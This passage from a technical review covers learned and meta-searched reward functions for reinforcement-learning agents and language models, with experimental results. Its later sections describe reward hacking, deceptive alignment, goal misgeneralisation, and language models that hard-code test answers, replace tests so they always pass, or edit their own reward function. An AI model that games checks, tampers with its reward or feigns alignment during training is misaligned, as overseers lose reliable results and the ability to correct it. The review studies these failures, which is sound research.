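| GSM8K | 64 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 |

On familiar household tasks, most of the gain comes from adding the extra scores, since a plain average does nearly as well as the learned formula. Searching for a formula matters far more on new household tasks, where the average barely improves on the success signal alone. In mathematics, the success signal is already a good reward, and DERL adds little.

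These gains require a lot of training. The household search trains 128 policies for 40 epochs each, or 5,120 epochs in all, while the final policy needs 100. A version that needs less compute divides one training budget into rounds and picks a new formula for each, so its search uses about as much compute as eight full training runs. This version reached 76.4% on new household tasks. It reached 98.2% on familiar science tasks but only 31.3% on new ones.

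Cheng and colleagues also compared proposers on GSM8K, using a smaller policy and an equal number of training runs. The policy reached 75.8% with the success signal alone, 76.5% with the best formula from random search, 77.2% with a formula from a prompted GPT-4o, and 79.2% with DERL. These results are good evidence that training the proposer helps, though only on one problem set.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) is closer to Eureka. A language model wrote 50 Python reward functions over five rounds. Each function was used alongside three fixed rewards for format and correct answers to train a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. The outer objective was F1, which combines precision and recall, on the GSM8K test questions.

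With the fixed rewards alone, F1 was 0.609. The best single addition raised it to 0.787, and the best combination to 0.795, with 66.0% of answers correct. Most of the additions did much less. The first ten averaged 0.596, slightly below the baseline, and the last ten averaged 0.632.

The reported gain is probably too high, because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final result. When they retrained the best combination three times, F1 averaged 0.785, so the result does not depend on one lucky training run. But retraining does not test whether the rewards work as well on new questions. As a control, they combined five randomly drawn rewards, and F1 fell to 0.047. They credit the gain to the feedback between rounds, but the control shows only that the choice of rewards matters. To isolate the effect of feedback, they would have to pick the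 best rewards from 50 written without it.

For open-ended questions, the reward often comes from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge model checks. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains a policy on a rubric in its inner loop. Its outer loop gives more weight to the criteria that the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous ones. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a rubric writer and a policy learn together on questions without a known correct answer, so the outer loop has no independent success check like the one in DERL. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the gradient approach to language models, adjusting the reward of an inner learner to improve a separate outer objective.

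### Confidence as a fixed intrinsic reward

Some methods reward a language model for a property of its own computation. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), INTUITOR trains a model with its certainty in its own answers as the only reward. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) computes a reward from the size of the gradient that each answer produces in the model. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for informative reasoning steps to the usual reward for a correct answer.

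These rewards are intrinsic, but researchers chose their formulas in advance, as with the curiosity bonuses described earlier. DACE, another method in the survey, also uses a fixed formula, although it rewards certainty on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones. The formula would become a learned reward if an outer loop adjusted it, for example by changing the size of the penalty to raise accuracy on held-out problems.

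The difference matters because a model can be confident and wrong, and a reward based only on confidence scores a mistake as highly as an equally confident correct answer. *rePIRL* (2026) reports that rewards based on confidence or entropy suffer from entropy collapse, in which the model's outputs lose their variety, and that performance gets worse later in training. An outer loop with a task score could reduce the weight on confidence when this happens, but a fixed reward keeps rewarding confidence.

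### High scores without the intended behaviour

An outer loop can reject rewards that produce the wrong behaviour, as it did in the boxes experiment, but only if it measures what the designer cares about.

The task score for Eureka's running humanoid is an early example of an incomplete measure. The standard search looked for a reward that did well on that score. In a second version, a person watched the robot and described in words how its gait should change. Ma and colleagues showed videos of both robots to 20 people, and a large majority preferred the second, although it ran a bit slower. By their account, its gait was also safer and more stable.

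*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives worse examples. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a reward from the search scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. In two other tasks, simulated humanoids had to walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the target reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and many policies flailed.

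To check whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote simple control programs by hand and found that a humanoid could earn a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. The benchmark's reward for walking multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires steps. The searches therefore found rewards that scored well on this outer measure, which was the wrong measure of walking.

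The raters were two of the study's own researchers, and the humanoid results come from only two tasks. This evidence is too limited to estimate how common such failures are, but the hopping program shows that a humanoid can earn the walking score without walking.

Replacing the score with a visual judge may not solve the problem. A camera doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and some of the clips the vision-language model rated didn't show the relevant part of the scene. The model's ratings were also least accurate for the highest-scoring policies, which are the most important ones to tell apart during a search.

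### Does readable code make these cases easier to catch?

Reading the code can reveal a fault in the reward itself. In the first round of one DERL search, the proposer wrote

$$\frac{g_1(g_2-1)}{2} + \frac{2(g_3+1)(g_4-1)}{3}$$

All four scores lie between 0 and 1, so neither term can be positive. Success makes the first term negative unless $g_2$ is exactly 1, so succeeding never raises the policy's reward and usually lowers it. A reader can work this out quickly without training a policy, and the trained policy completed no validation tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting generated rewards before deployment, and note that short formulas make this possible.

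Code written by a language model can be harder to check because its variable names suggest that it works. Ma and colleagues print a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. One term has the name "angular velocity penalty", and it subtracts

$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$$

when the object's rotation speed $\omega$ is above 0.5. The penalty is about 0.2 just above this threshold, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and almost zero at a speed of 2. The object therefore loses less reward the faster it spins, which is the opposite of what the name implies. Ma and colleagues present this term as one of the search's improvements.

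Even a reader who understands every term in a reward formula may not be able to tell whether a given term belongs there. Another DERL formula, $g_1 + g_2 g_3/2 - g_4/3$, lowers the reward when the agent's final steps get good ratings. The subtracted term could be a useful correction or an accident. The same formula led to a validation score of 0.859 in one round and 0.898 two rounds later, a difference of about half the range of scores in the later round.

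Comparing the code with the benchmark's reward does not help much either. In the 2026 comparison, the researchers measured how far each search's best reward was from the benchmark's, after removing differences due to potential-based shaping. Five rounds of search generally did not bring the rewards closer, and the distance was almost uncorrelated with the policies' scores. This is expected, because an internal reward need not resemble the designer's measure.

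Readable code therefore makes some faults easier to catch, mainly wrong signs and rewards that ignore the task. It is much less useful when the outer measure leaves something out. The humanoid benchmark's reward function is readable code written by people, but it still rewards hopping backwards. In the scratching task, the evidence of harm was the contact force and the policy's poor score on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. To catch such cases, a designer has to measure things the search was not optimizing.

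## From the designer's intention to the agent's learned goals

The humanoid that hopped backwards earned a high walking score because the extrinsic reward did not match the designer's intention. An agent with a learned internal reward can also depart from that intention because its internal reward differs from the extrinsic reward, and because the policy it learns may pursue something other than the internal reward.

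*The Technical Alignment Problem* (Byrnes, revised January 2026) uses the boat-racing game Coast Runners as an example of a gap between intention and extrinsic reward. The designers wanted the boat to follow the course, but the agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire.

The bonus for drinking in Hungry-Thirsty, which the designer's count ignores, is a gap between extrinsic and internal reward.

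*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap between internal reward and learned goal with a hypothetical agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A policy that heads for doors and one that heads for anything red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the red-seeking policy goes to the wrong things, and may do so very competently.

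An outer loop is designed to let the internal reward differ from the extrinsic reward, because a limited agent can earn more extrinsic reward by learning from a different one. The loop doesn't change the gap between the extrinsic reward and the designer's intention. In Coast Runners, circling scores higher than finishing the race, so a search for internal rewards would keep one that leads the boat to circle and drop one that leads it to finish.

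An outer loop that searches over reward functions also doesn't ensure that an agent's learned goal matches its internal reward. If all the test mazes have red doors, a policy that seeks doors and a policy that seeks red things get the same score. Testing a reward in many environments helps only to a limited extent, because each agent may still learn in only one of them. For example, food is in different corners in different Hungry-Thirsty environments, so the search would reject a reward for standing in the top-left corner. But the food never moves during an agent's lifetime, so the agent's table of values doesn't distinguish going to the food from going to the corner where the food is.

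### What extrinsic return reveals about the internal reward

The outer loop evaluates a reward function only by what agents do after learning from it, so two reward functions that lead to equally good behaviour get the same score. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how large such groups of reward functions are. They study algorithms that infer a reward from data such as demonstrations, but their method also applies here. They group reward functions that produce the same data, and show that if one kind of data can be computed from another, the computed kind is at least as ambiguous about the reward. An agent's extrinsic return can be computed from a full record of its behaviour, so it can't reveal more about the internal reward than that record does.

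Even the complete set of best policies leaves a great deal open. A reward function $R_2$ has the same best policies as $R_1$ if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are best under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state. Someone could pick any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, give the best actions whatever reward makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything lower. Multiplying the reward by a positive number satisfies the condition, and so does potential-based shaping. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward does too, because it is the same as shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. If the task can end, the potential of a final state has to be zero, so a constant bonus is no longer shaping and can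 make it worthwhile to put off the end.

Rewards in places the best policy never goes are even less constrained. Suppose an agent can stay in a room, where it gets an internal reward of 1 per step, or leave through a door. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. In a second room behind the door, the agent would get 100 per step, which is worth 1,000. If going through the door costs 1,000, leaving is worth

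$$-1{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000=-100$$

and the best policy is to stay. A reward function with no penalty at the door and no reward behind it has the same best policy. Nobody who watched perfect agents in the first room could tell these two reward functions apart, but an agent that started in the second room would stay there under one of them for a reward the designer never meant to give. Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom is general. The only restriction is that the steps leading to unvisited states may have to offset what lies beyond. The reward for steps that no agent can reach in training is completely free.

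Reward functions can also treat chance outcomes differently and still be equivalent in training. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time in training. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 26.25 for success and −226.25 for failure. If the success rate drops to 50%, the constant reward still averages 1, but the other averages −100. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the probabilities change, a reward function that was equivalent in training can have any average. This result only applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not just on the state and the action.

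These results assume unlimited data and agents that follow a best policy or a known noisy version of one. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms may not find the best policy, so it may matter how a reward ranks the others. The outer loops described earlier also score agents while they learn, so their scores can reflect some differences that the theory leaves out. An exploring agent would sometimes go through the door, incur the penalty and then stay in the second room, which would lower its extrinsic return. In Hungry-Thirsty, subtracting a constant from the reward changed how much agents ate even though the best policy stayed the same. For agents that choose better actions more often but not always, multiplying the reward by a constant also changes behaviour.

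But differences between an agent's reward and its designer's can also go unnoticed when the agent is a limited learner, even if they would matter for a perfect one. The Acrobot reward scored well, although an agent that maximised it perfectly might never finish the task.

Good extrinsic return therefore shows that one kind of agent did well after learning from a reward function in the environments the search sampled, but it is weak evidence about what that function rewards. In the Pong experiment, the search for a losing agent kept a reward function that rewarded nothing. In LIRPG, the meta-gradient shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic, so the outer loop stops correcting the reward function, whatever it rewards by then.

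How much this matters depends on the form of the reward function. A table with one number for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst has no separate entry for an unfamiliar place. A neural network assigns a value to every possible input, and its values for inputs unlike those in training depend mainly on how it happens to generalise. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. An outer loop gets this benefit if the environments differ in ways that make rival reward functions produce different behaviour.

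### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when a trained network has an objective of its own. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A person optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap is not an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

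The process that trains the network is the base optimiser, and it selects networks by the base objective. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and call its objective the mesa-objective. Assuming that the network finds the best policy for its objective, they summarise the relationship as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

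The base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ scores the policy $\pi_\theta$ and does not directly score the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so training accepts any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data.

More informative training data doesn't always help an agent learn the intended objective. In one example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. The delay makes it possible in principle to work out that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. Training selects networks by their behaviour, so it can't favour the one with the right objective.

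Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason training might favour a substitute for the base objective. A network that pursues only the base objective has to work out at every step which nearer results would contribute to it. If training builds a useful substitute into the mesa-objective, the network can use its limited computation to plan better instead. This closely resembles the argument for giving a limited agent an internal reward. Niekum's evolved programs and the thirst term spare agents from having to discover that water matters, and a mesa-objective could similarly spare a network from having to work out which nearer results matter, without anyone having searched for a reward.

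A learned goal that substitutes for the designer's goal can fail when new options appear. A cleaning robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor cleans as intended until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it again. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network represents the base objective and pursues it during training only so that training won't change its mesa-objective. High extrinsic return would then be no evidence that the two objectives agree.

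Few of the agents in the earlier experiments could be mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues say a table that stores a separate answer for each input is never one, which rules out the Q-learning agents in Hungry-Thirsty. Such an agent has a learned goal only in the sense that its behaviour can be described as if it had one. Hubinger and colleagues call this goal the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the behaviour. Recurrent policies like those of RL² are better candidates because their memory lets them run a learning process of their own.

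One of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestions for making mesa-optimisers less likely resembles reward search. People would write the optimisation procedure themselves, and training would supply only its objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's PGRD method works this way, changing a planner's reward but not its planning algorithm. The objective is then explicit, though it may still be the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as "still only speculative", and most of their argument concerns future systems.

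### Whether trained agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) expects that agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO generally won't be reward optimisers, although researchers often describe trained agents as trying to maximise their reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

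Turner's argument starts from the premise that a reward during training makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin then, so the update strengthens computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. It would strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if considerations about reward had already influenced what the robot did. If the robot later learns that the button changes its network, Turner sees no reason why it should want to press it. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

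LIRPG's policy-gradient update is consistent with this description, since the return only scales the update. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or predict it.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Selection for reward therefore doesn't favour agents that care about reward over agents that care about the goal.

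Another objection is based on theorems that guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the best policy. If a huge reward exists anywhere, such an algorithm will eventually learn to obtain it, including by tampering with the source of the reward. Turner accepts the theorems but points out that they assume very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also grants that trained agents may come to care about reward to a lesser degree, as some people do.

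Part of the disagreement is over what "target" refers to. Training adjusts a policy to get more reward, while a finished policy chooses actions to bring about some result, so reward can be the target of training without being the target of the policy. *Two Notions of a Goal* applies a similar distinction to Turner's claim. It points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while people keep learning as they act.

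Turner also claims that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for reinforcing behaviour than as a statement of how good outcomes are. Researchers who study optimal rewards already treat internal rewards this way. For example, the penalty that Zheng and colleagues' reward network gave just before two objects swapped values made the policy quicker to change, but didn't mean that the better object had become bad. Turner himself names reward shaping as the clearest exception to the habit of reading rewards as preferences.

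His argument does not apply to every agent in the earlier experiments. Sorg's planners compute the reward of imagined futures and choose the action with the best total, so they pursue their internal reward as far as their models and foresight allow. But they pursue the events to which the reward function assigns value, and would tamper with the function only if they considered that possibility while planning and rated it highly. A Q-learning agent falls between these cases, since it picks actions using learned estimates of future reward, which can be wrong where it has little experience.

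### Reward and the learned value function

Byrnes describes a hypothetical future AI that would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would imagine plans and judge them with a learned value function, which the reward function would correct once the results were known. He defines inner alignment as agreement between the value function's estimate of a plan and the reward the plan would eventually bring.

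He describes several ways the two can disagree. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards but assign different values to new plans. An agent that has lost reward whenever someone caught it lying could learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. An agent can also credit the wrong cause, as a person might come to fear the identical twin of someone who once hit them. It may also have no concept that matches what the reward function responds to, and early in training it certainly will not.

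In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would give the drug a high reward, but their learned value function gives the plan to take it a low value, and they act on that value. Some people also take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is good for them, but if an agent did the same, its programmer could no longer use the reward function to predict what the agent would do.

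Byrnes and Turner both reject the idea that an agent must end up wanting its reward. But Byrnes expects continued training to bring the agent's motivations closer to the reward function, including its errors, whereas Turner expects an agent to settle on a goal that accompanied reward in the past and then protect it. If Byrnes is right, prolonged training makes the odd values of a learned internal reward more important, because the agent increasingly acts on them. If Turner is right, what the agent was doing when the rewards arrived matters more.

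Closing the gap completely would also be a problem, because a value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate highly a plan to take over the reward mechanism and set it to its maximum. A value function that rates this plan as bad is inaccurate and therefore misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each update by whether it brings the agent closer to their intention, even if the update makes the value function a worse predictor of reward.

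### Agents that run past the coin

The best-known experiments on this gap use CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. They then tested agents in levels with the coin in a random reachable place. Agents often missed the coin and skilfully reached the end of the level. The failure became less common as the researchers increased the share of training levels with randomly placed coins.

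*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that an agent trained in the usual levels typically ignores a coin placed in the middle. But when training coins were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, agents later found coins anywhere in it. At least in this game, a fairly small amount of variety in the coin's position was enough for agents to learn to seek the coin rather than the wall behind it.

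A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right, and reports the same failure. It also tested an algorithm called ACE, whose agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and reports that this agent generalised to the coin correctly. If the result holds more widely, an agent could correct some errors of this kind from unrewarded experience, but one game is limited evidence.

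These experiments isolate the gap between reward and learned goal unusually well. The designers wanted the agents to get the coin, the extrinsic reward was for getting it, and the agents learned from that same reward, but they still learned to do something else.

The experiments don't show what kind of process produced the behaviour. An agent that plans a route to the right-hand wall and an agent that has learned to keep moving right would both run past the coin, but only the planner would be a mesa-optimiser. The results also fit Turner's account, since training strengthened whatever had led to the coin. They fit Byrnes's account too, since a value function trained on these levels could rate the right-hand end as highly as the coin.

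With a learned internal reward, the same levels could cause the same error both when the reward is selected and when the policy is trained. If the coin were always at the right, the outer loop could select a reward for moving right, because that reward would help agents reach the coin sooner. An agent could then learn to run right even if it pursued its internal reward perfectly. If a more careful search produced a reward for approaching the coin, the policy could still learn to run right unless the coin's position also varied during that agent's own training.

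### What language models learn to pursue

Language models are a harder case, partly because they have already processed many texts about reward functions, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's argument relies on agents not starting out with thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He noted in 2022 that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, and he has since said that he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then.

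Trained language models get reward in ways nobody intended. Some write programs that hard-code the test answers instead of solving the problem. *Reward Function Design* mentions a coding task in which a model could score well by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. These cases are evidence of a gap between the designer's intention and the extrinsic reward, but they are not good evidence that a model values reward for its own sake, because a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would behave the same way.

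A more direct test is to let a model change its own reward. Anthropic trained Claude models on a series of tasks that gradually led towards this, and the final model edited its reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The result is evidence against a strong drive to tamper, and Turner sees it as support for his view. But the test would not detect a model that pursued reward without tampering, by choosing ordinary answers purely because they would score well.

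A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether the model is pursuing reward. If the model writes that some answer will get a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Researchers would have to separate these possibilities by experiment, for instance by offering the model a choice between finishing a task and raising its score without finishing it, across many kinds of task.

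Byrnes doubts that today's language models are much evidence either way about reinforcement learning agents. He thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that this also explains why they usually follow instructions in a common-sense way. He expects his concerns to apply to future language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

### Two gaps with one name

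Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" for agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective. With both an outer and an inner loop, it is unclear which is the base optimiser. They treat evolution as a base optimiser that produced human brains with objectives different from its own. By analogy, the outer loop would be the base optimiser and the internal reward would be the agent's own objective. But they also describe meta-optimisers, which produce or tune base optimisers. On that reading, the outer loop is a meta-optimiser, policy training is the base optimiser, and the internal reward is the base objective.

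Byrnes warns that "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" are each used in two ways, and he applies them to a reward function and a learned value function. He uses outer alignment to mean that the reward that trains the agent matches the designer's intention, regardless of any steps between them. He therefore discusses a built-in reward for curiosity under outer alignment, although someone who treated the outer loop as the base optimiser would call it a case of inner misalignment. The table shows how each usage classifies a mismatch.

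| Mismatch between | Outer loop as base optimiser | Policy training as base optimiser | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and extrinsic reward | outer | outer | outer |
| Extrinsic and internal reward | inner | outer | outer |
| Internal reward and learned goal | no separate term | inner | inner |

Byrnes adds that his division sometimes fails when a reward depends on what happens inside the agent, not only on its visible behaviour. Several internal rewards described earlier do this, including the Dark Room penalty for going where the agent's own model predicts badly.

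Some plausible claims depend on switching between these meanings, such as the claim that the boxes and foraging experiments prove inner misalignment is useful. Agents in those experiments did better with an internal reward that differed from the designer's, and the researchers chose that difference by testing its effects. Nobody selects the way a policy departs from its internal reward in a new environment, so the experiments don't show that such a departure is useful.

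Training the agent on the extrinsic reward itself closes the gap between the two rewards, but it can leave inner misalignment in place. The CoinRun agents learned from the designer's own reward and still ran past the coin.

Inferring an agent's goals from its internal reward function has the same weakness. It works fairly well for a planner that uses the function in its calculations, but a trained policy may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward.

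A policy that pursues its internal reward more faithfully does not always serve the designer better. In the Acrobot case, an agent that followed that reward more faithfully could have done worse at the task.

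## Whether a learned internal reward misleads an agent when conditions change

An outer loop can reject a harmful reward function only if the harm shows up in its own tests. That is the basis of an argument that a reward which once helped an agent may later mislead it:

1. The outer loop selects a reward for its effect on one kind of learner in one set of environments.
2. The selected reward gives value to useful means, such as drinking, as well as to the end the designer cares about.
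3. The learner or the environment changes, and the means no longer serve the end.
4. The outer loop has stopped by then, so nothing corrects the reward.
5. The agent therefore keeps pursuing the means, at a cost in extrinsic return.

Each of these steps holds in some cases and fails in others.

### When a rewarded means stops being useful

A reward for something useless doesn't always make an agent perform worse. Suppose that in Hungry-Thirsty, thirst no longer prevented eating. The best reward function from the original search would still give a hungry agent 0.04 more per step for not being thirsty. But its highest reward, 1.0, is for being fed and thirsty, so the agent would get the most reward by staying at the food and never drinking, which is also what the designer would want.

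The foraging reward would do worse. It gives 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for an action the agent has not taken lately. Suppose the worms began to reappear at once in the same place. An agent could then eat on every step, but it would always be repeating itself and would get only 0.147 per step. An agent that toured the corridors and repeated each action only every 20 steps would get 0.989 × (1 − 1/20), or about 0.94 per step, without eating at all.

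A reward for a means is most dangerous if the means and the end never competed during the search and start to compete later. In Hungry-Thirsty, drinking took time away from eating, so agents with too large a bonus ate less and the search rejected their rewards. In the foraging world, the next worm was always somewhere else, so touring the corridors rarely made the agent miss a meal, and the search could accept a very large bonus.

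### A different learner

Booth and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on what happens when the learner changes. Let $M$ be the designer's measure, $D_1$ the learning contexts in which someone chose a reward function $r_1$, and $D$ a wider range of contexts. They call $r_1$ overfit if there is another reward function $r_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_1]>\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M\mid r_2]\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_1]<\mathbb{E}_{D}[M\mid r_2]$$

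They trained ten Q-learning agents per setting on each of their 5,196 reward functions, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. They compared the rankings of the reward functions between settings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

One reward function in the list gives an agent 0.1 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Booth and colleagues tested it again with 1,000 new agents per setting. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents were not hungry for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With 0.99, the range was 5,000 to 20,000. A likely reason is that an endless run of −1 rewards has a discounted sum of −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, so the values in the agent's table take much longer to settle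 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 reward functions written by experts, using Q-learning and three neural-network methods: PPO, A2C and DDQN, a variant of DQN. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, while A2C agents averaged 107. In 30 further runs per algorithm, the estimated ranges were about 95,000 to 183,000 for DDQN and at most 59,000 for A2C. The gap remained large but narrowed, probably because the researchers had picked an extreme case.

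The designer's own count of steps without hunger was the best reward function for both PPO and A2C, which are policy-gradient methods. The best reward functions differed in the other five pairings of algorithms. A designer who expects to switch between similar algorithms may therefore do well to keep the extrinsic reward.

Booth and colleagues classed 15 of 22 experts (68%) as having overfit their reward functions. The 22 were those who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that encoded the task at least in easy layouts. They replaced each expert's algorithm with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, and counted the submitted reward function as overfit if another that the same expert had tried did clearly better with any of the three. One expert tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031. These results show that many submitted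 reward functions transferred badly, but not that they had worked better with the experts' own algorithms.

The rewards in this study all came from people or a fixed list, so it is indirect evidence about evolved or gradient-learned rewards. Booth and colleagues nevertheless suggest that automated reward search should tune the reward and the rest of the learner together. Such methods usually set the reward first and then tune the rest, so the final learner differs from the one the reward was chosen for.

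A learned reward can correct for an error in a particular learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient programs leave out a factor that should shrink the updates from later steps. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable internal reward and discount factor can restore the correct update. If the designer then switched to an algorithm without the error, the algorithm and the learned reward would both shrink those updates.

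A change of learner is not always harmful, though: Zheng and colleagues' reward network also worked for Q-learning agents.

### A different environment

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study also wrote rewards that failed when the layout changed. They had to find a reward function that would work wherever the food and water were. The researchers computed the best policy under each reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the designer's count did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

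One expert, working in a 4 by 4 grid, assigned a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1.0 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets about 0.45 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that goes back and forth between water and food gets about 0.6 per step when they are three steps apart, but only about 0.4 when they are nine steps apart. At the longer distance, with hunger and thirst working as before, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry.

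Metoyer's reward, which a search produced, gives more direct evidence, because it failed once a single action could relieve all of the agent's artificial needs. But Sorg and colleagues' penalty for going where the agent's model predicts badly carried over from the Dark Room to Windy World, since doing so was a mistake in both. A reward transfers if the regularity it relies on still holds in the new conditions.

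### Habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use the optimal reward framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Their Q-learning agents receive

$$f=w_1\,r+w_2\,[\,r-Q(s,a)\,]+w_3\,[\,r-\rho\,]$$

where $r$ is the designer's reward, $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent has come to expect from the action, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level. The $w_2$ term models habituation, because a reward the agent expects adds less. The $w_3$ term models comparison with a standard. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level separately in each world.

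The first worlds are 7 by 7 grids with food worth 1, poison worth −1, and squares that are hard to leave. The table gives the average lifetime total of the designer's reward, and the best aspiration level for agents that used only the comparison term.

| World | Designer's reward | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison | Best aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 | 0.9 |
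| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 772 | 757 | 0.05 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 | 0.9 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it makes familiar places unattractive. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives the agent a reward of −0.9, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried.

Habituation helps most when the food moves. A small demonstration uses four squares, a discount factor of 0.99 and an aspiration level of 0.95. An agent with the designer's reward eventually values the food square at 100, because it expects a reward of 1 on every future step. An agent that only compares its reward with the aspiration level values the square at 5, and one that also habituates values it at 1.04. When the food disappears, the first agent has to unlearn its high value before it leaves, while the other two soon look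 elsewhere.

The food moved during every lifetime in the search, so the outer loop selected these internal rewards for helping agents cope with that change. Their success does not contradict the argument, which concerns changes that the outer loop did not sample.

The last column of the table suggests that such a change could make an agent's aspiration level unsuitable. The best level drops from 0.9 to 0.05 only because the agent can no longer stay at the food. In a larger 13 by 13 world with the same rule, it is 0.001. Dubey and colleagues did not test agents that brought an unsuitable level from one world to another, but when they varied the level within one world, agents did worse with levels above or below the best one. An agent with a level of −0.1 would get a reward of 0.1 on every empty square and would probably never find the food.

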